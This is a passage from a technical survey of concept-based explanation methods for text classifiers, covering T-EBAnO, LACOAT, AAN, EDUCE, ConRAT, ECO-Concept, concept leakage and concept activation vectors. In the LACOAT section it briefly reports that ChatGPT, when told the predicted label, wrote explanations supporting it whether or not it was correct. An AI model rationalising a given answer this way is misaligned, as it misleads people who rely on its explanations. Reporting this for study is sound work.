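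Ventura and colleagues call a group highly influential if its nPIR is at least 0.5. When the original probability is 0.99, a fall to about 0.56 reaches this threshold. A two-class classifier would still choose the same label at 0.56, so removing a "highly influential" group doesn't necessarily change the decision.

One example is the text "This film was very awful. I have never seen such a bad movie." BERT labelled it negative with a probability of 0.99. Removing the cluster "was, awful, bad, movie" changed the label to positive, with an nPIR of 0.984. Removing the first sentence had no effect, presumably because "bad" in the second sentence was enough for a negative label. An nPIR of 0 therefore doesn't prove that the classifier ignored the removed words. The example also shows the main advantage of clusters, which is that words in different sentences, such as "awful" and "bad", can be removed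 together.

### Choosing the number of clusters

T-EBAnO tries every number of clusters K from 2 up to the square root of n + 1, rounded down, where n is the number of words in the text. It scores each cluster by

0.6 × nPIR + 0.4 × (1 − share of the text's words in the cluster)

and replaces negative scores with 0. The program then picks the K that produced the highest-scoring cluster and presents that cluster as the explanation.

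For the nine-word review "Yesterday I saw a movie that positively surprised me", the program tries K = 2 and K = 3. With two clusters, the better cluster contains three words and has an nPIR of 0.990, so its score is 0.6 × 0.990 + 0.4 × 6/9 = 0.861. With three clusters, the best cluster contains two words and has an nPIR of 0.999, so its score is 0.911. The program therefore chooses K = 3.

The weights of 0.6 and 0.4 are a compromise between choosing influential clusters and keeping their share of the text small. In a test on 512 news texts, increasing the weight on influence from 0.4 to 0.6 raised the average nPIR of the chosen clusters from 0.54 to 0.61, but also their share of the text from 21 to 25 per cent.

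Unlike the elbow method and the silhouette, this procedure chooses K by its effect on the classifier's prediction. But for a review of 224 words, it tries every K from 2 to 15, which produces 119 clusters, and one of them may change the prediction by chance.

To find out how much luck matters, Ventura and colleagues compared the clusters with at least five times as many random groups of words. Some random groups reached an nPIR of 0.9, but they needed more words. For film reviews, three quarters of the clusters with an nPIR of at least 0.9 contained less than 35 per cent of the text, compared with less than 55 per cent for random groups. The model's vectors therefore help to find the influential words, although removing a third of a review is still a drastic change.

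### Clusters compared with parts of speech and sentences

T-EBAnO can also remove a whole sentence or every word of one part of speech, such as adjectives. Ventura and colleagues compared these groupings with embedding clusters on two classifiers. One was a BERT model that labelled 400 film reviews as positive or negative. The other was an LSTM (long short-term memory), an older type of network that processes words in sequence, which labelled 2,250 online comments as toxic or clean. The table shows the percentage of texts for which each method found at least one highly influential group.

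| Groups removed | BERT, one group at a time | BERT, also in pairs | LSTM, toxic comments | LSTM, clean comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding clusters | 75 | 86 | 98 | 12 |
| Parts of speech | 33 | 70 | 98 | 8 |
| Sentences | 22 | 30 | 76 | 2 |

Embedding clusters did far better than parts of speech on BERT when the program removed one group at a time. The difference shrank when the program could also remove pairs of groups. On the LSTM, where the figures include pairs, there was almost no difference.

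The comparison favours embedding clusters because they provide more candidates to try. The five part-of-speech groups (adjectives, nouns, verbs, adverbs and everything else) make only 15 candidates when pairs are included, while a long review can have over a hundred clusters before any pairing. This difference probably explains part of the clusters' lead.

The LSTM's clusters also differ because they come from its only embedding layer, which was built from static GloVe vectors, so they don't reflect how the later layers use context. They may also group opposites, such as praise and criticism, and the effects of removing both at once can cancel out.

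Neither classifier's results suggest that removing groups of words can explain every prediction. Across all three methods, only 15 per cent of the clean comments had a highly influential group. Ventura and colleagues suggest that a comment is clean unless it contains something toxic, so there are no particular words whose removal would make it toxic. For example, removing words from "The meeting starts at noon" would not make it toxic.

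### Are the influential clusters concepts?

In one case, BERT wrongly labelled a favourable film review as negative with a probability of 0.99. The cluster that T-EBAnO chose as the explanation contained only two occurrences of the word "there". Deleting both changed the label to positive and lowered the probability of "negative" to about 0.37 (an nPIR of 0.651). This is a useful warning that the prediction was unreliable, but "there" is not a concept that explains anything about the film.

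For another review, T-EBAnO divided the words into 15 clusters and chose one with an nPIR of 0.899. Ventura and colleagues describe this cluster as "an apparently random pool of words" from different sentences and parts of speech. T-EBAnO doesn't name clusters or check whether they have a theme, so the reader has to find the theme, if there is one.

Results were more favourable in a survey where 108 researchers and students rated how relevant 40 highlighted groups of words were to the predicted label. Their ratings generally increased with nPIR. However, the survey used only correctly classified texts and paired each with one highly influential group and one neutral group. People can often tell these apart from their own knowledge of what makes a comment toxic, so the survey mainly measures plausibility. It excluded cases like the review with "there", in which the model's reasons differ from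 a person's.

Ventura and colleagues also compared T-EBAnO with LIME and SHAP, two widely used attribution methods. For each method, they deleted the words it chose, about 20 per cent of each film review. The probability of the predicted label fell by an average of 71 per cent for T-EBAnO, 59 per cent for SHAP and 48 per cent for LIME. T-EBAnO had an advantage because it picks its clusters by almost the same test, deleting them and keeping the one with a large effect. It took 38 seconds per review, compared with 304 for LIME and 484 for SHAP.

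### Adding up the local results

An explanation of one prediction is called local, and an account of the classifier's general behaviour is called global. T-EBAnO produces a global account by collecting the most influential cluster from each text. It reduces every word in these clusters to its dictionary form, so that "films" counts as "film", and computes a Global Absolute Influence (GAI) for each word w and class c:

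GAI(c, w) = sum of the nPIRs of w's clusters / number of texts that the classifier assigned to c

The sum leaves out negative values and counts every occurrence of a word in a cluster. For example, suppose a classifier labels four reviews as positive, and "great" occurs once in the top clusters of two of them, with nPIRs of 0.9 and 0.7. The GAI of "great" for the positive class is then (0.9 + 0.7)/4 = 0.4.

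A second score, the Global Relative Influence (GRI), is the word's GAI for one class minus its average GAI for the other classes, with negative results set to 0. If "great" has a GAI of 0.40 for positive reviews and 0.05 for negative reviews, its GRI for positive reviews is 0.35.

For the toxicity classifier, the words with the highest GAI for toxic comments included "stupid" (0.31), a politician's surname (0.28), "people" (0.26), "idiot" (0.17) and "white" (0.15). "Woman" and "black" each had a GRI of 0.10 for toxic comments. Ventura and colleagues see this as evidence that the model may have learned prejudices from its training data. In a separate example, the classifier gave a politician's name followed by "is an awesome man" a 0.17 probability of being toxic, but the probability was 0.89 when the same name was followed by "is an intellectual".

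The results for film reviews show a weakness in the method. "Film" had a GAI of 0.60 for positive reviews and 0.25 for negative ones, so its GRI for positive reviews is 0.35, about twice the 0.17 for "great". (The paper gives 0.35 for "movie" and 0.11 for "film", but its GAI values imply the reverse.) The scoring method is a simpler explanation for this high score than BERT treating "film" as a good sign, though BERT may do that to some extent. Every word in a cluster receives the cluster's full nPIR, so "film" gets as much credit as "great" when the program removes them together. The global account also selects clusters by nPIR without the penalty for size, so it can include large clusters with many incidental words.

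The global account also drops the clusters and lists only separate words. It could place "great", "good" and "love" near the top without showing whether the model treats them as one theme.

### Matching a text to training examples

*Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (Yu, Dalvi and colleagues, 2024) presents LACOAT (Latent Concept Attribution), a four-step method that builds on the clusters Dalvi and colleagues found inside BERT. In an example the paper uses to illustrate the steps, a BERT model fine-tuned to classify film reviews wrongly labelled a negative review as positive. The review included the phrase "laughing stock", which the model may not have recognised as an insult.

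The program clusters the training data once, before anyone asks about a particular review. It applies Dalvi and colleagues' clustering procedure to the training sentences and the fine-tuned model. It drops words that occur fewer than five times, keeps up to 20 randomly chosen occurrences of each remaining word, and forms 400 clusters per layer for the sentiment task.

The clusters also include a special marker that BERT places at the start of every text. BERT's layers add information from the rest of the text to the marker's vector, so a cluster of markers groups whole sentences rather than individual words. The classifier uses only the marker's final vector to choose a label.

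**Selecting the important words.** LACOAT computes attributions by integrated gradients, a method published in 2017. A gradient measures how quickly the output changes when one input number changes slightly. Using the gradient at the actual input can be misleading, because when a classifier is already almost certain, a small change to even an important word may have little effect. Integrated gradients instead starts from a vector of zeros, moves to the actual vector in small steps, and averages the gradient along the way. The contribution of each number is

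contribution = (actual value − starting value) × average gradient

Suppose the output is x × y, with x = 2 and y = 3. The gradient for x equals y, which rises from 0 to 3 along the path and averages 1.5, so x contributes 2 × 1.5 = 3. The gradient for y equals x, which averages 1, so y contributes 3 × 1 = 3. Together they add up to the full output of 6. A word's attribution is the sum of the contributions from all the numbers in its vector.

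LACOAT selects words in order of attribution, starting with the highest, until they make up at least half of the total. If "dreary" has 40 per cent, "wasted" 25 per cent and "superb" 15 per cent, it selects "dreary" and "wasted". In the last layer, the marker gets the highest attribution because the classifier uses no other vector. For the "laughing stock" review, LACOAT therefore selected the marker rather than a word.

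To find the matching cluster, a logistic regression classifier takes the selected vector and estimates the probability that it belongs to each of the 400 clusters. The classifier learned this from the training vectors, using their cluster numbers as labels. Dalvi and colleagues had found that choosing the nearest cluster centre, though easier, was inaccurate.

Five random sentences from the cluster that matched the example review included both praise, such as "manages to charm", and criticism, such as "never quite lives up to its promise".

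LACOAT gives ChatGPT the review and the sentences or words from the cluster, and asks what they have in common. In the example, ChatGPT replied that there was no clear relation between the sentences. Yu and colleagues withhold the predicted label because, when they included it, ChatGPT wrote an explanation that supported the label whether or not it was correct.

The researchers then replaced "laughing" with "kidding", and BERT changed its label to negative. The review now matched a different cluster, whose sentences ChatGPT described as expressing "negative opinions and criticisms". (A caption in the paper's appendix gives the correct label as positive, but the main text and ChatGPT's description both suggest it is negative.) A user might have taken the mixed cluster as a warning that the original prediction was doubtful, but one example can't show how often such warnings are right.

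The matching step can pick the wrong cluster. On training vectors held out from the logistic regression, it picked the correct cluster almost every time in BERT's lower layers, but only 68 per cent of the time in the last layer of the sentiment model. The correct cluster was among its top five choices 94 per cent of the time. Yu and colleagues think the clusters lie close together in the last layer, so the wrong cluster may often be similar to the right one. Even so, about a third of the explanations may show examples from a cluster the review doesn't belong to.

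### How the explanation changes by layer

LACOAT can explain a prediction using any layer. In one example, a RoBERTa sentiment model classified a review. The most important word at layer 0, the input to the first full layer, belonged to a cluster of comparatives and superlatives. The word was negative, but the cluster also contained positive words, so the cluster reflected grammar rather than sentiment. At layer 6, the matching cluster contained negative adjectives and adverbs. At layer 12, it consisted of whole sentences similar to the review.

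Yu and colleagues conclude that clusters match the sentiment of the input more closely in later layers, and that the last layer gives the most informative explanations. They called a cluster positive or negative if more than 90 per cent of its members came from sentences with that label, and mixed otherwise. Their counts of these clusters suggest that the change happens rather late in the layers.

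| RoBERTa layer | Negative clusters | Positive clusters | Mixed clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0 | 355 |
| 6 | 45 | 1 | 354 |
| 8 | 116 | 25 | 259 |
| 9 | 226 | 126 | 48 |
| 12 | 254 | 126 | 20 |

By this measure, layer 6 was no more divided by sentiment than layer 0, so the negative cluster in the example may not be typical of the middle layers. The measure could also miss some negative clusters, because negative words like "tedious" can occur in favourable reviews, and a cluster of them would then count as mixed.

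Although the last layer is preferred, its explanations for sentiment consist of sentences rather than words, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that sentence clusters are harder to interpret than word clusters. A reader who wants to know what the review has in common with five other reviews has to work it out or rely on ChatGPT.

Clusters can also differ between models that make the same prediction. XLM-RoBERTa and RoBERTa were trained on the same labelled data, and both made the correct prediction for one input. The matching cluster in XLM-RoBERTa was large and varied, with many words about finance, while the one in RoBERTa was small and consisted mostly of units of measurement.

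### Did people find the explanations useful?

Four annotators judged LACOAT's explanations of 50 predictions, of which 28 were correct and 22 were wrong. The results, which Yu and colleagues combined across annotators, were as follows:

| Question | Correct predictions (28) | Wrong predictions (22) |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a relation between the input and the cluster? | 28 yes | 20 yes |
| Does the cluster help you understand the prediction? | 27 helps | 17 helps |
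| Does ChatGPT's text help you understand it? | 16 helps | 1 helps |
| Does the text describe the cluster accurately? | 17 yes | 5 yes |
| Is the text relevant to the task? | 17 yes | 6 yes |

The annotators found the clusters much more helpful than ChatGPT's descriptions of them. For wrong predictions, ChatGPT usually wrote that the input and the cluster were unrelated, which most annotators considered a hindrance. This answer could be accurate if the cluster is mixed, but the reader still doesn't learn what went wrong.

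The high scores for clusters are weaker evidence than they seem. Annotators saw a relation in 48 of the 50 cases, but neither this study nor Dalvi and colleagues' earlier one included random clusters for comparison. The annotators also reported only whether they felt helped, which, as Jacovi and Goldberg warned, doesn't show whether an explanation is faithful.

In a second evaluation, four annotators compared LACOAT with integrated gradients and with COCKATIEL, another method that explains predictions by concepts. They scored each method's usefulness from 1 to 3 on 100 samples, with ties allowed. Depending on the annotator, LACOAT scored at least as high as both other methods on 72 to 87 per cent of the samples. When the annotators' scores were averaged, it did so on 89 per cent.

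These percentages include ties. If an annotator scored every method at random, LACOAT would equal or beat both of the others 52 per cent of the time. LACOAT's actual percentages were clearly higher, but the annotators also saw more material from it. Its explanations covered layers 0, 6 and 12, while integrated gradients covered only layer 0 and COCKATIEL only layer 12. Yu and colleagues wanted to show each method at its best, but the result doesn't show how much of LACOAT's advantage came from its clusters and how much from covering three layers.

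### Removing the matching cluster

Yu and colleagues also tested whether the clusters affect predictions. They averaged the training vectors in the cluster that matched a text, subtracted this average from the marker's vector in RoBERTa's last layer, and ran the classifier again. As a control, they subtracted random vectors of the same length.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Predictions changed | Changed by random vectors |
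|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 96.31% | 55.91% | 43.98% | 0.14% |
| Toxicity | 91.55% | 51.78% | 46.44% | 0.13% |
| Comparing two sentences | 87.69% | 82.08% | 8.83% | 0.55% |

The paper's headline figure of "up to 46%" comes from the toxicity task, which showed the largest effect, and applies to one model and one layer. In the sentence-comparison task, fewer than one in eleven predictions changed. Yu and colleagues suspect that the information needed for this task is spread over several clusters.

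The contrast with random vectors is large but not very informative. In a space of 768 dimensions, a random vector is almost at right angles to any given direction, with a typical cosine of about ±0.04, so subtracting it hardly affects the few directions that the classifier uses. The cluster's average, however, is likely to be close to the vector the program subtracts it from. If the marker's vector is (9, 2) and the cluster's average is (8, 2), subtraction leaves only (1, 0). This removes nearly everything the vector contained, including information unrelated to the cluster's theme. Removing only one direction would be more selective.

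In the last layer of the toxicity model, 594 of the 600 clusters were at least 90 per cent toxic or 90 per cent non-toxic, so subtracting the average of a toxic cluster would remove evidence of toxicity in general, whatever the cluster's specific theme. The test supports the claim that these vectors matter to the prediction. To show that a specific theme matters, such as insults about intelligence, one could subtract the average of a different toxic cluster and check whether that changes fewer predictions.

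### Words in the text or examples from training?

The two methods give different information about a review. For "A superb cast wasted on a dreary script", T-EBAnO might return the cluster "wasted, dreary" with an nPIR of 0.8, which means the classifier became much less confident in "negative" when those two words were removed. The score doesn't show how "tedious" would affect the prediction, because that word isn't in the review.

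LACOAT might match "dreary" to a middle-layer cluster of "tedious", "dull" and "lifeless". This explanation extends to other words, but it only establishes that the model's vector for "dreary" resembles its vectors for those words. Attribution shows that "dreary" mattered, but the model may have used a different property of the word from the one it shares with the cluster. The removal test doesn't settle this, because it changed only the marker's vector in the last layer and didn't test the word clusters in lower layers.

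T-EBAnO can fail to find an influential cluster, as it did for most clean comments. LACOAT always returns a cluster, because its logistic regression must assign one. It can therefore show similar comments from the training data for a clean comment, but it also returns the most probable cluster for a text unlike anything in training.

Comparing a text with similar training examples is particularly useful for investigating mistakes. RoBERTa labelled one harmless comment containing religious and cultural terms as toxic. The matching cluster was full of insults, and ChatGPT noted that both the cluster and the comment involved religion and culture. Yu and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate such topics with abuse. In another case, a model labelled a review negative although its official label was positive. The matching sentences criticized films, as the review did, and the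 researchers concluded that the official label was wrong.

LACOAT needs enough training data to form clear clusters. Yu and colleagues found that with fewer than 1,000 examples, the clusters became sparse and lacked a clear theme. T-EBAnO can work without the training data because it needs only the text and access to the model's vectors.

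## Does it help to build the classifier out of word clusters?

T-EBAnO and LACOAT look for clusters in a classifier that was trained without them. Other methods build the clusters into the classifier, so that every prediction has to pass through them. Lebret and Collobert did this with clusters they had formed beforehand. In later designs, the clusters form during training, without supplied word lists or labelled concepts.

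In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) prefer such designs to post hoc explanations because a model that was not trained with the concepts may not use them.

### From keywords to concepts to a label

*Corpus-level and Concept-based Explanations for Interpretable Document Classification* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduces the Abstraction-Aggregation Network (AAN). An encoder such as BERT first computes a contextual vector h(t) for each word t. Two attention steps then combine these vectors into one vector for the document.

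The first step, abstraction, uses a learned vector g(k) for each concept k. Every concept divides a total weight of 1 among the words of the text:

a(k, t) = exp(g(k) · h(t)) / Σ exp(g(k) · h(s)), with the sum running over all words s in the text

Words whose vectors have a large dot product with g(k) get most of the weight, so g(k) works like a cluster centre. The concept's own vector, v(k), is the average of the word vectors weighted by a(k, t).

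The second step, aggregation, gives each concept a weight b(k). A small network computes these weights from the vectors v(k), and they also add up to 1. The document vector is the sum of b(k) × v(k) over all concepts, and a final two-layer network turns it into a probability for each label.

Suppose the text is the headline "Striker joins Boston" and there are two concepts, one for sporting roles and one for places. If the first concept's dot product is 2 with "striker" and 0 with the other two words, "striker" gets a weight of 0.787 and the others get 0.107 each. Suppose also that the second concept's dot product is 2 with "Boston" and 0 with the others, and that the concept weights are 0.7 and 0.3. The weight of "striker" in the document vector is then 0.7 × 0.787 + 0.3 × 0.107 = 0.58. "Boston" gets 0.31 and "joins" gets 0.11.

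Shi and colleagues used two methods to make the concepts more distinct. The first is a penalty that increases when concepts attend to the same words, but it also decreases when a concept puts all its weight on one word. The second sets a few concept weights to zero at random during training, so that the network can't rely on a single concept. Without the second method, one concept took 82 per cent of the weight for sports articles, and the word lists were incoherent.

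### Business and Sports

The researchers trained an AAN with ten concepts on news articles in five categories. For each category, they listed the words that received the most attention from each concept, relative to how often the words occurred. They scored each concept by its weight in the articles the model assigned to that category.

| Concept | Business score | Business words | Sports score | Sports words |
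|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.173 | inc, corp, massachusetts, boston | 0.119 | jr, fox, espn, boston |
| 1 | 0.168 | economy, retailer, company, startup | 0.176 | quarterback, player, striker, champion |
| 7 | 0.151 | biotechnology, banking, tech, startup | 0.165 | nhl, mets, soccer, nets |
| 6 | 0.124 | economic, health, banking, finance | 0.147 | tennis, sports, soccer, golf |
| 4 | 0.107 | financial, economic, banking, auto | 0.139 | baseball, basketball, nba, nfl |
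| 9 | 0.086 | boston, massachusetts, cambridge | 0.060 | philadelphia, indianapolis, boston |
| 2 | 0.054 | economist, executive, spokesman | 0.100 | coach, manager, commissioner |
| 5 | 0.056 | mostly punctuation, itunes, inc | 0.055 | mostly punctuation, sides, newcomers |
| 3 | 0.026 | punctuation and word fragments | 0.022 | punctuation and word fragments |
| 10 | 0.000 | punctuation, comment, insurance | 0.000 | punctuation, finishes, gymnastics |

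Shi and colleagues call concept 9 "locations" and concept 2 "occupations", and these names fit both categories. Concept 1 is harder to name. They call it business terminology in one category and sports terminology in the other, although both word lists come from the same vector, g(1). "Words typical of the article's category" would fit both lists, but that name hardly explains why an article is in Business. Concepts 7, 6 and 4 share so many words that they may not be separate themes.

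The researchers call concepts 5, 3 and 10 meaningless and conclude that they have the least influence. This is roughly right, although in Business, concept 5 scored slightly higher than the occupations concept. The design may encourage meaningless concepts, because each concept must distribute its full weight even in a text with nothing that fits it.

In a single article, a meaningless concept can outweigh a meaningful one. Shi and colleagues show a Business article about a Boston investment firm's advertising campaign. Concept 5 had a weight of 0.103, nearly all of it on one special character, while concept 4, which picked out "investment" and "money", had a weight of only 0.047. The top concept, at 0.180, attended mainly to "com" and "boston". The article uses "com" only in a notice that the full story is available to subscribers of *The Boston Globe*'s website.

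This clue helps anyone checking the classifier. Many of the Business articles came from that newspaper, so the classifier treated "boston" and "massachusetts" as evidence of business news. In a classifier for film reviews, the numbers 8, 7 and 9 were among the strongest signs of a positive review, because reviewers often include a score out of ten.

Using the concepts reduces accuracy only slightly. The table compares ordinary attention networks with AANs that used ten concepts and the same rate of random zeroing as in the examples above.

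| Encoder and design | News | Film reviews | Beauty products |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary attention | 92.28% | 92.60% | 93.72% |
| BERT, AAN | 92.14% | 92.14% | 93.58% |
| Longformer, ordinary attention | 92.04% | 93.74% | 94.50% |
| Longformer, AAN | 91.64% | 92.86% | 93.75% |

With test sets of 4,000 or 5,000 texts, most of these differences could be due to chance. An older convolutional network without a pretrained language model scored between 88 and 90 per cent.

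### The naive Bayes test

To check whether the keywords mattered to the predictions, Shi and colleagues tried to reproduce the labels from the keywords alone. They used a naive Bayes classifier, which multiplies a score for each word as if the words were independent. It took the five words with the most attention in a test document and chose the label with the highest product:

score of label l = Π (importance of w for l + λ), with the product running over the selected words w

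A word's importance came from its attention in the training texts, and the constant λ prevents any one word from dominating the result.

The naive Bayes classifier agreed with the AAN on 84 to 85 per cent of texts. Disagreement was also a useful warning that the AAN might be wrong. For news, the AAN was wrong on 20 per cent of the texts where the two disagreed and on 6 per cent of those where they agreed.

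However, two fairly accurate classifiers will often agree whatever words they use. The published figures for film reviews imply that naive Bayes was right about 84 per cent of the time and the AAN about 93 per cent. If their mistakes were unrelated, the two classifiers would agree on about 79 per cent of reviews. They actually agreed on 85 per cent, but reviews that are difficult for both could account for some of the difference.

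The test also evaluates the keywords, not how they are grouped into concepts. Shi and colleagues ran it on an ordinary attention network, which has no concepts, and agreement was again 84 to 86 per cent.

### Excerpts instead of single words

A single word often leaves out what the writer said about a subject. *EDUCE* (Bouchacourt and Denoyer, 2019) had already used excerpts of 3 to 10 words. For each concept, it selects one excerpt, averages its static word vectors, and decides from the average whether the concept is present. The final classifier receives only these yes-or-no answers, so with ten concepts it can distinguish at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different texts.

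This strict limit lowered accuracy. On AG News, a collection of news articles in four categories, EDUCE was right 87.5 per cent of the time, compared with 92.1 per cent for a network that used the full text. On a collection of encyclopedia entries, the figures were 97.0 and 98.75 per cent.

Bouchacourt and Denoyer trained a separate classifier to guess which concept had produced an excerpt. It was right 78 per cent of the time on AG News, but only 31 per cent when they left out the part of EDUCE's training that rewards consistent concepts. Without that part, EDUCE predicted labels slightly better, with 88.2 per cent accuracy, so a model can classify text accurately even when its concepts are jumbled. Even with the full training, one concept included both "launch of a video display chip" and "his ever-growing swimming", and the researchers admit that this concept is less clearly defined.

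*Rationalization through Concepts* (Antognini and Faltings, 2021) introduces ConRAT, which, like EDUCE, selects one excerpt per concept and decides whether the concept is present. But ConRAT also passes the excerpts' words to a network that computes a score for each label from each excerpt. Passing on the words preserves more information than EDUCE's yes-or-no answers. The final score for each label is a weighted sum over the concepts present.

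Antognini and Faltings trained ConRAT on the overall ratings of beer reviews and kept the five of its ten concepts that overlapped least. They matched these by hand to appearance, aroma, palate, taste and overall impression. On average, 50 per cent of the words in ConRAT's 20-word excerpts lay in passages that people had marked for the matching aspect. The best competing method reached 42 per cent, even though it had the advantage of being trained separately on each aspect's rating. ConRAT predicted the overall label correctly 91.4 per cent of the time, as did a network that was given the whole review.

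Here too, clearer concepts came with lower accuracy. In a version with five concepts and 10-word excerpts, removing the penalty for overlap raised accuracy from 89.6 to 91.1 per cent, but the share of words in the right passages fell from 48 to 32 per cent. Antognini and Faltings attribute the extra accuracy to spurious correlations, meaning clues that happen to go with the label in the data.

### Training on a language model's judgement

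Sun and colleagues' ECO-Concept rewards concepts for being easy to describe. RoBERTa encodes the text, and the program compares each word's vector with 20 learned concept vectors. Unlike the AAN, it divides each word's weight among the concepts, instead of dividing each concept's weight among the words. It then adds up each concept's weights over the text, and these 20 totals are the only input to the final classifier:

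score of a label = Σ W(k) × t(k), with the sum running over all concepts k

Here t(k) is the concept's total and W(k) is its weight for that label. For example, a concept with a total of 2 and a weight of −1.5 for "five stars" lowers that label's score by 3.

After a first round of training, GPT-4o receives the ten strongest examples of each concept and either writes a short description or answers that it found no relation. GPT-4o-mini then uses the description to mark each word in other strong examples as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). Further training reduces the squared difference between these marks and the concept's actual weights, and important concepts count for more.

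Suppose the description is "crisp taste" and the text contains "crisp" and "Tuesday", so the marks are 1 and 0. If the concept's weights for these words are 0.9 and 0.1, the squared differences add up to 0.02. If they are 0.1 and 0.9, the sum is 1.62, and training will change the concept much more. For a concept without a recognisable meaning, the program sets all marks to 0, which reduces the concept's activity. In the experiments, the descriptions stopped changing within three rounds.

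Sun and colleagues tested ECO-Concept on seven tasks. The last two columns show results from a test in which people looked at four highlighted examples and picked the one that didn't belong to the concept. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

| Task | RoBERTa accuracy | ECO-Concept accuracy | Concepts with a clear meaning | Odd one out: ECO-Concept | Odd one out: best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
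| Restaurant reviews, 1–5 stars | 68.2% | 69.7% | 60% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Beer reviews | 88.2% | 88.5% | 85% | 75.0% | 63.3% |
| Hotel reviews | 98.1% | 98.1% | 75% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Film reviews | 93.7% | 93.7% | 65% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| News categories | 94.1% | 94.1% | 70% | 90.0% | 76.7% |
| Real or fake news on Twitter | 82.8% | 82.8% | 60% | 86.7% | 85.0% |
| Purpose of a scientific citation | 85.8% | 86.0% | 60% | 70.0% | 68.3% |

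ECO-Concept matched or slightly exceeded the accuracy of an ordinary RoBERTa classifier on every task, so using concepts does not have to reduce accuracy as it did in EDUCE. But 15 to 40 per cent of the concepts had no clear meaning even after training for comprehensibility. Sun and colleagues concede that no number of concepts guarantees that all of them will be meaningful. The human test is better evidence than the share of clear concepts, because that share depends on descriptions generated with the same prompt that guided the training.

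Another experiment tested whether the explanations helped people predict the model's output. It used 20 beer reviews and 20 news articles, and three people answered each question.

| Explanation | Beer: correct | News: correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 70.8% |
| ECO-Concept | 98.3% | 86.7% |
| COCKATIEL (post hoc) | 96.7% | 83.3% |

ECO-Concept's explanations clearly helped participants, but its lead over COCKATIEL was one answer out of 60 for beer and two for news. Participants also saw how much each concept contributed to each class. ECO-Concept's prediction is just the sum of these contributions, so participants could sometimes work out the answer without understanding the concepts. Predicting the output for an altered text, as in Mayne and colleagues' test, would be harder.

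### Are these models faithful by construction?

Antognini and Faltings write that the excerpts ConRAT selects are faithful by definition, though not automatically understandable. The scope of such a faithfulness claim depends on what reaches the model's final stage.

| Model | What the final stage receives | How it gets a label |
|---|---|---|
| AAN | one vector for the document | a two-layer network |
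| EDUCE | a yes or no for each concept | a weighted sum |
| ConRAT | the words of the excerpts | a network for the excerpts, then a weighted sum |
| ECO-Concept | one total for each concept | a weighted sum |

In EDUCE and ECO-Concept, each concept's contribution to a label is known exactly. In ConRAT, each excerpt's contribution is known exactly, but the contributions of the words in it are not. In *RANCC*, Babiker, Kim and Goebel (2020) raised the same problem with earlier models that select an excerpt and classify it with a complex network, because a reader learns which words the model used but not how it used them.

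The AAN has the weakest claim to explaining its predictions, because a concept's weight shows how much of the document vector comes from that concept but not whether it counts for or against the label. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) notes strong evidence against treating attention weights in general as causal explanations.

Even when a concept's contribution is exact, the name people give the concept may be wrong. To address this, Sun and colleagues train the concept's weights to match its description. Human raters also gave the descriptions average scores of 4.1 to 4.6 out of 5 for agreement with the highlighted text. However, both the training and the ratings used the concept's strongest examples. A concept's total also includes weak matches, so 100 words with a weight of 0.03 contribute more than two words with a weight of 0.9. ECO-Concept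 limits this by assigning each word mainly to a few concepts, but a good description of the strongest examples may still miss part of the total.

A different problem is leakage, where a concept's number carries information that doesn't belong to the concept. Write C for whether the concept is really present, Ĉ for the model's representation of it, and Y for the label. Espinosa Zarlenga defines leakage from the task as

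I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. For example, if every restaurant review mentions food, the fact that a review mentions it provides no information about whether the review is positive. But the encoder processes the whole review. If it produces a food total of 2.1 for positive reviews and 1.9 for negative ones, the final classifier can get the label from the "food" concept alone. The explanation would then credit food for a judgement that the encoder may have based on the service.

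EDUCE leaves less room for this because its yes-or-no answers come from static word vectors and can't encode small differences. But the network that chooses the excerpts has access to the whole text, so its choices can carry extra information.

Wrong names and leakage can occur separately. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that concepts can be unfaithful without leakage, and that a classifier can use leaked information even when the concepts are faithful. High accuracy doesn't rule out leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that encoded a basketball team's name in the concept "young", which helped it predict the label "male".

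One test is to keep only concepts that should be irrelevant and see how well the model still predicts the label. For the AAN, these could be the punctuation concepts. BERT's vector for a full stop depends on the surrounding text, so it might well carry information about whether an article is about sport. Shi and colleagues' naive Bayes test can't detect such leakage, because it uses the words and not their vectors.

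Espinosa Zarlenga replies that some leakage is useful. A set of concepts is rarely complete, and a model that classifies reptiles without a concept for scales will make mistakes unless the missing information reaches it another way. He also argues that with an incomplete set, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. This is a good defence of the model's accuracy, but a reader who assumes the "food" number measures only food is still misled if it also contains the reviewer's opinion of the service.

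He proposes judging such models partly by what happens when someone corrects their concepts. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses the same test. If a model relies on what its concepts mean, replacing their predicted values with the true ones should improve its predictions. This is easy to check when people have already labelled the concepts. The groups in the AAN and ECO-Concept have no true values until someone names them and labels texts by hand, work these designs were supposed to avoid.

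## How can one test whether a model uses sentiment?

In the methods described so far, an algorithm forms the groups and people name them. Researchers can also start with a named concept, such as negative sentiment, collect examples of it, and test whether the model's output depends on it. This way, they don't have to guess what the concept means, but they can't discover concepts they didn't think to test.

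### Turning examples into a direction

The usual tool is the concept activation vector (CAV), a direction that separates a concept's examples from other examples. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced it for image classifiers, to answer questions such as how much stripes matter to the label "zebra". For text, the steps are:

1. Collect sentences that express the concept and a set of random sentences.
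2. Run both sets through the model and save their vectors at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of vectors.
4. Take the direction at right angles to the boundary between them, pointing towards the concept's examples.

A simpler version subtracts the average vector of the random sentences from the average vector of the concept's sentences. If the random average is (0, 1) and the concept average is (3, 5), the difference is (3, 4). Scaling it to length 1 gives the CAV (0.6, 0.8).

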